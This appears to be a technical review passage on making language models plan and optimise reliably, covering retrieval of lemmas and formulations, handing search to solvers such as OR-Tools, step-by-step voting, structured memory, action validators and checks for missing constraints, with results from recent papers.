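Yang, Tazwar and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*, compared several kinds of help on 34 proof tasks from robotics papers. In each task, the model has to prove that a route-planning algorithm's cost never exceeds a certain multiple of the lowest possible cost. The prompt could include the lemmas (intermediate results) used in the published proof, the multiple itself, or both. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved.

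| Model | No help | Lemmas | Known multiple | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 32% | 32% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 35% | 32% | 38% |
| Grok 4.1 | 15% | 29% | 18% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9% | 44% | 24% | 32% |

On average, the lemmas raised success from 15% to 35%, and the known multiple raised it to 26%. The real advantage of the lemmas may be larger, because models without the multiple had to find the correct one and then prove it. A general template for step-by-step reasoning hardly changed the quality of the proofs when the prompt contained no other help, so relevant knowledge mattered more than prompting style.

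A search could hardly return anything more useful than these lemmas, which together outline the proof. Most attempts still failed, often because a model applied a lemma without checking its conditions. For example, the 3/2 guarantee for Christofides' algorithm requires the triangle inequality, which ticket prices can violate, so a proof about ticket prices can't rely on it. A store of known results should therefore include each result's conditions, and the prompt could contain an instruction to check every condition.

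Yang and colleagues also removed the names of well-known problems and algorithms, because a name could prompt a model to recite a proof from its training data. This makes the test fairer, but someone who just wants a correct proof should leave the names in.

For optimisation problems, a system can retrieve the formulation of a similar problem (its variables, constraints and objective) along with code that passes it to a solver. Roy (2025), in *Optimization and Constraint Modeling using LLMs with a Retrieval Augmented Generation Process*, built a store of 500 such examples, all written by GPT-5. Qwen 3 30B tried 25 problems from each of three benchmarks, both without retrieval and with up to three retrieved examples. Retrieval raised its accuracy from 40% to 72% on NL4OPT, from 40% to 56% on MAMO Easy and from 32% to 56% on MAMO Complex.

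In total, Qwen solved 46 of the 75 problems with retrieval and 28 without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Roy accepted answers within 5 units of the correct value without retrieval but required a match within 0.001 with it, which puts retrieval at a disadvantage and so can't explain the gain. Qwen's low score without retrieval is a bigger concern. DeepSeek-R1 scores 77% on MAMO Easy without retrieval, so the examples may mostly have helped Qwen with basics such as writing working solver code.

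Roy's system also filters out poor matches. It computes a similarity score between the new problem and the retrieved one, accepts the example at 0.88 or above, and discards it below 0.70. Between those scores, a language model decides whether the example's structure is useful. If the system rejects every example, the model answers without retrieval. Filtering is sensible because two problems about hospital staff may sound alike but need different constraints. Roy didn't test the filter separately, so its contribution is unknown.

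Retrieval can also supply ideas rather than complete solutions. *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes machine-learning programs for contests on the website Kaggle. The system searches research papers and winning entries from similar contests, but the researchers blocked access to solutions for the current contest. They removed one component at a time and measured the percentage of human contestants that the system beat.

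| Version of the system | 11 recent contests | 15 older contests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 14.0% | 47.6% |
| Without retrieval | 11.6% | 45.1% |
| Without merging of good programs | 9.5% | 38.5% |
| Without early scoring | 7.4% | 41.6% |

Kulibaba and colleagues argue that retrieval matters more in recent contests, where removing it lowered the score by 17% of its value, compared with 5% in older ones. But the loss was about 2.5 percentage points in both groups, and with so few contests it could be partly chance. Removing either of the other components did more harm. One of these, early scoring, predicts a program's final result from a short training run, which allowed the system to complete 12.5 rounds of improvement within its time limit instead of 4.1. Testing many ideas quickly seems to have helped more than retrieving better ones.

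### Letting a solver do the search

A language model doesn't have to find the best solution itself if it can state the problem in a form that a solver accepts. *Planning Anything with Rigor* (Hao, Zhang and Fan, 2024) describes LLMFP, a system built on this principle. One of the paper's examples is about a coffee company, and a smaller version of it is enough to show how the model translates a problem for the solver.

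Supplier A can deliver up to 60 sacks of beans at 3 per sack, and supplier B up to 80 sacks at 5 per sack. Roasting costs 1 per sack. The company's cafés need 90 sacks of roasted coffee, as cheaply as possible. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of sacks bought from each supplier and $r$ the number roasted. The problem becomes

$$\begin{aligned} \text{minimise} \quad & 3a + 5b + r \\ \text{subject to} \quad & a \le 60, \quad b \le 80, \quad r \ge 90, \\ & r \le a + b, \quad a, b, r \text{ whole numbers} \ge 0. \end{aligned}$$

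The first row of constraints comes from the description. The second row contains the implicit constraints that the company can't roast beans it hasn't bought or buy a negative number of sacks. In the solver's solution, the company buys 60 sacks from A and 30 from B, for a total cost of 420.

If the model omits the constraint $r \le a + b$, the solver buys no beans and reports an optimal cost of 90, which is obviously wrong. If the model instead omits $b \ge 0$, the answer is still 420, and the mistake only appears when demand falls to, say, 50 sacks. The solver then buys 60 sacks from A and −10 from B, for a cost of 180, when the true minimum is 200. A correct answer to one instance is therefore weak evidence that the formulation is right. *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), cites a finding that a model can reach the optimum with only half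 of the required constraints.

To find implicit constraints, LLMFP has the model check how each pair of variables is related. The model then describes each variable in a fixed format and writes code for an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints or proves that none exist. After the code has run, the model reviews each stage and repairs the first one it marks as wrong. Across nine kinds of planning problem, LLMFP found optimal plans 83.7% of the time with GPT-4o and 86.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that planned directly, did so about 46% of the time. All three models are now old, and newer ones are much better at planning without a solver.

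A stored formulation is also easier to reuse than a stored answer. When the cafés' demand changes, the company only has to replace one number and run the solver again. The solver may still be slow, since many of these problems are NP-hard.

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent results for 100 problems with 4,577 instances. Each model wrote one program per problem in each of three forms: an ordinary Python algorithm, Python code that passes constraints to the solver OR-Tools, and MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints. The MiniZinc versions also used OR-Tools. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of all instances solved correctly within 256 seconds, and the second is the share of returned answers that were correct.

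| Form of the program | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python algorithm | 63% / 81% | 61% / 86% | 29% / 61% |
| Python with OR-Tools | 70% / 89% | 72% / 88% | 44% / 84% |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 52% / 92% | 54% / 93% | 30% / 89% |

Python with OR-Tools solved the most instances for every model. MiniZinc solved fewer even though it used the same solver, probably because the models are less proficient in the language, but its answers were the most reliable. Most of the failures were timeouts.

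Wrong answers are more dangerous than timeouts because they look like solutions. With OR-Tools, GPT-5.3-Codex's programs returned about one wrong answer for every eight correct ones. Wang and colleagues examined 750 instances in which an OR-Tools program returned an answer that broke the problem's real constraints, and traced all of them to mistranslation. In 38%, the model dropped one or two constraints from a long description. Another 36% came from ambiguity about the output format, which is partly a fault of the test. In 16%, the model treated the problem as a different, familiar one, for example by forcing a shopper to visit every market when a few would do. A retrieved formulation could easily cause this last mistake.

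Asking the models to also make the search efficient helped little. The typical speed-up was between 3% and 12%, and DeepSeek's accuracy with OR-Tools fell from 44% to 37%. Models added unproven limits on the variables, which could exclude the right answer, or replaced a complete search with an approximate one. The two stronger models' accuracy changed by less than 4 points in either direction. Wang and colleagues recommend that the model state the problem and leave the search to the solver. But the models they tested had only four rounds of repair, so the advice may not apply to agents that can measure many versions of an algorithm and keep the best.

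### One step per call, with a vote

Some procedures need a language model at every step, for example to read a message and apply a rule to it. A system can then limit the effect of mistakes by giving each call a single step and comparing several answers for that step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning.

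Every prompt contained a rule for choosing the next move, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned one move and the resulting position. The system sampled answers until one of them had $k$ more votes than any other, then passed the winning position to the next call. If a single answer is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right answer with probability

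$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

A model that is right 99.9% of the time on each step has practically no chance of completing a million steps without voting. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance of a perfect run to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and their system made no errors.

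The whole run takes a little over 3 million calls, because most steps need exactly three votes. The necessary lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$, so the total cost grows in proportion to $s \ln s$. At 99% accuracy per move, calls of 1,000 moves each would cost over 10,000 times as much as single-move calls, because the model would rarely produce a 1,000-move answer without an error.

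Voting fails if the model is more likely to choose a wrong move than the right one on even one step, because more votes then make the error more certain. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this risk by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since the model was wrong about 10% of the time once an answer ran past roughly 700 tokens. One step still took 18 rounds of voting. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) makes the related point that when voters' errors are correlated, majority voting still makes some errors however many voters are added.

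Voting also requires answers that match, and two correct programs can be written differently, which splits the vote. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting among five samples added only 2 percentage points on MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises.

Other researchers had also split the Tower of Hanoi into short requests, and their models still failed. Voting explains much of the difference, but the supplied rule matters too, because it determines the next move from the current position alone. In the 8-puzzle experiment, models chose one legal move at a time without such a rule and solved no puzzles. Someone who wants a model to follow a long plan should therefore try to turn the plan into such a rule. That isn't always possible, and Meyerson and colleagues accept that their method can carry out a strategy but not invent one.

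### Showing the model only the current instruction

Short calls also keep old text out of the context. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) does this with a "structured context window", an external memory divided into blocks. The model sees one block at a time, containing an instruction and whatever the model needs to carry it out. The model writes down any actions, adds new instructions to the memory, and names the block to read next. For example, an instruction to move five disks becomes an instruction to move four, a single move, and another instruction to move four.

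They trained very small models from scratch on such instructions, so the algorithm was in the training data and not in the prompt. In Blocksworld, the models solved every test problem with 5 to 40 blocks after training on 500 examples of each size. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 15 disks, the models solved an average of 92% of puzzles when 5% of the instructions were missing from training. Most failures came from errors in the block numbers. When the memory worked as a stack, so that the model always read the top instruction and needed no numbers, it solved every puzzle up to 20 disks without voting.

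The method works because it turns a long task into many repetitions of short, familiar instructions. A 20-disk solution has over a million moves, but in this form it consists of at most a few hundred distinct instructions, most of which the model had seen in training.

A short context isn't enough if the model can't carry out a single step. Futuhi and Sturtevant tested Qwen3.5-9B on maze searches in the same loop. It failed every test, usually on the first step, with or without reasoning and with or without an example in the prompt. Their own model, trained on this exact task, failed one search out of 450, even though Qwen3.5-9B is nearly 800 times larger. Each step required the model to write out the whole maze again for every possible move, which is harder than reporting where a few disks are. GPT-4.1-mini's success suggests that prompting can be enough for a simpler step.

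### Blocking actions that break the rules

When a task has exact rules, a program can check each action before it takes effect, but most agents lack this check. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each on 50 planning tasks, including the placement of hospital patients. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan in advance, but only 40% when it acted step by step and a single impermissible action ended the run.

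An impermissible action ended about two thirds of the step-by-step runs on solvable tasks. The agents could ask for the current state at any time, but did so before only 7% of their actions. Having a second copy of the model review each action before the agent took it didn't help. About as many impermissible actions got through as without the reviewer, and 15% of the runs exceeded their limit on calls because of it, up from under 1%. The reviewer read the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state, so it had no better information. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) likewise stresses that a check should observe the result by a different route from the one that produced it.

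Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues therefore recommend a reliable validator that intercepts impermissible actions, though they didn't test whether agents would recover after a rejection. Evidence from earlier experiments is mixed. When software blocked illegal moves in the Tower of Hanoi, models kept returning to the same positions. In navigation, short corrections worked well, and these told the model which moves were open. A validator could do the same by giving the reason for each rejection, but the model would also need a plan. Where the task allows it, the safest arrangement is to validate a complete plan before the agent acts.

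A validator also can't show an agent when to stop trying because a task has no solution. The models recognised unsolvable tasks in only 9% of the runs on them. A planner or solver that can prove a task unsolvable is a better tool for deciding when to stop.

### Keeping the retrieved solution as a fallback

When the system can score solutions, it should keep the retrieved one and accept an edit only if it scores better. If the score is exact, the result cannot be worse than the unchanged copy. This rule would have kept the tournament's winning program when GPT-5 Pro's edit made it worse. If the old solution no longer fits the new instance, the system can fall back on a mechanical repair, such as adding a new city to a tour by cheapest insertion.

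Software should apply the rule, because models don't do so reliably, as Claude's final submissions in *InnovatorBench* showed.

Noisy scores need more care. Suppose the system accepts an edited program if it wins at least 55 of 100 matches against the original. An edit that is exactly as good as the original passes this test about 18% of the time. If the model tries ten such edits, the chance that at least one passes is about 87%. The system should therefore replay any apparent improvement on fresh matches before accepting it. In an auction, the system should also test the edited program against other opponents, since a program that beats the original may still do worse against them.

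### Where no reliable check exists

The fallback rule needs a trustworthy score, and a solver doesn't provide one for the formulation. It can prove that an answer is optimal for the constraints it received, but not that those constraints match what the user meant. Peran and colleagues describe a test on retail problems in which 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's formulations ran and produced a solution, but only 0.5% were correct. Feeding error messages back to the model addresses only ordinary coding errors, which account for 21% to 31% of failures.

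One partial check for a missing constraint is to change a number in the problem and see whether the optimal cost changes. If supplier A's limit drops from 60 sacks to 40, the coffee company's cost should rise from 420 to 460. If the model has left that limit out, the cost stays the same. ReLoop, a method that works this way, raised Claude Opus's share of correct formulations from 22.6% to 31.1%. But an unchanged cost doesn't prove that a constraint is missing. Lowering supplier B's limit from 80 to 70 doesn't change the cost even in a correct formulation, because the company buys only 30 sacks from B.

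The check also has to identify which number in the code is the limit. ReLoop relies on a language model for this, as *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out. That paper instead has the model list every quantity in the description before it writes any code, so that software can compare the list with the text. Behavioural tests of this kind still miss some errors. In one case reported in *ORSMT* (2026), ReLoop accepted a program that allowed some solutions the mathematical model ruled out and excluded others the mathematical model allowed. Simpler checks can catch particular mistakes. For example, *OptiLoop* (2026) looks for costs that appear in the data but not in the code.

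Even published answers can be unreliable, since the survey reports annotation error rates of 15% to 54% in optimisation benchmarks. Proofs in ordinary language are also hard to check. In the path-planning study, GPT-5.2 marked the proofs, including its own, using the published proof as a guide, and people checked the quality of its marking. A user with a new algorithm would have no published proof to guide the marking.

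Whether a plan works in the physical world depends on how well the rules describe that world. A validator can confirm that a delivery route meets every capacity limit and deadline in its data, but the route will still fail if one of the roads is closed.
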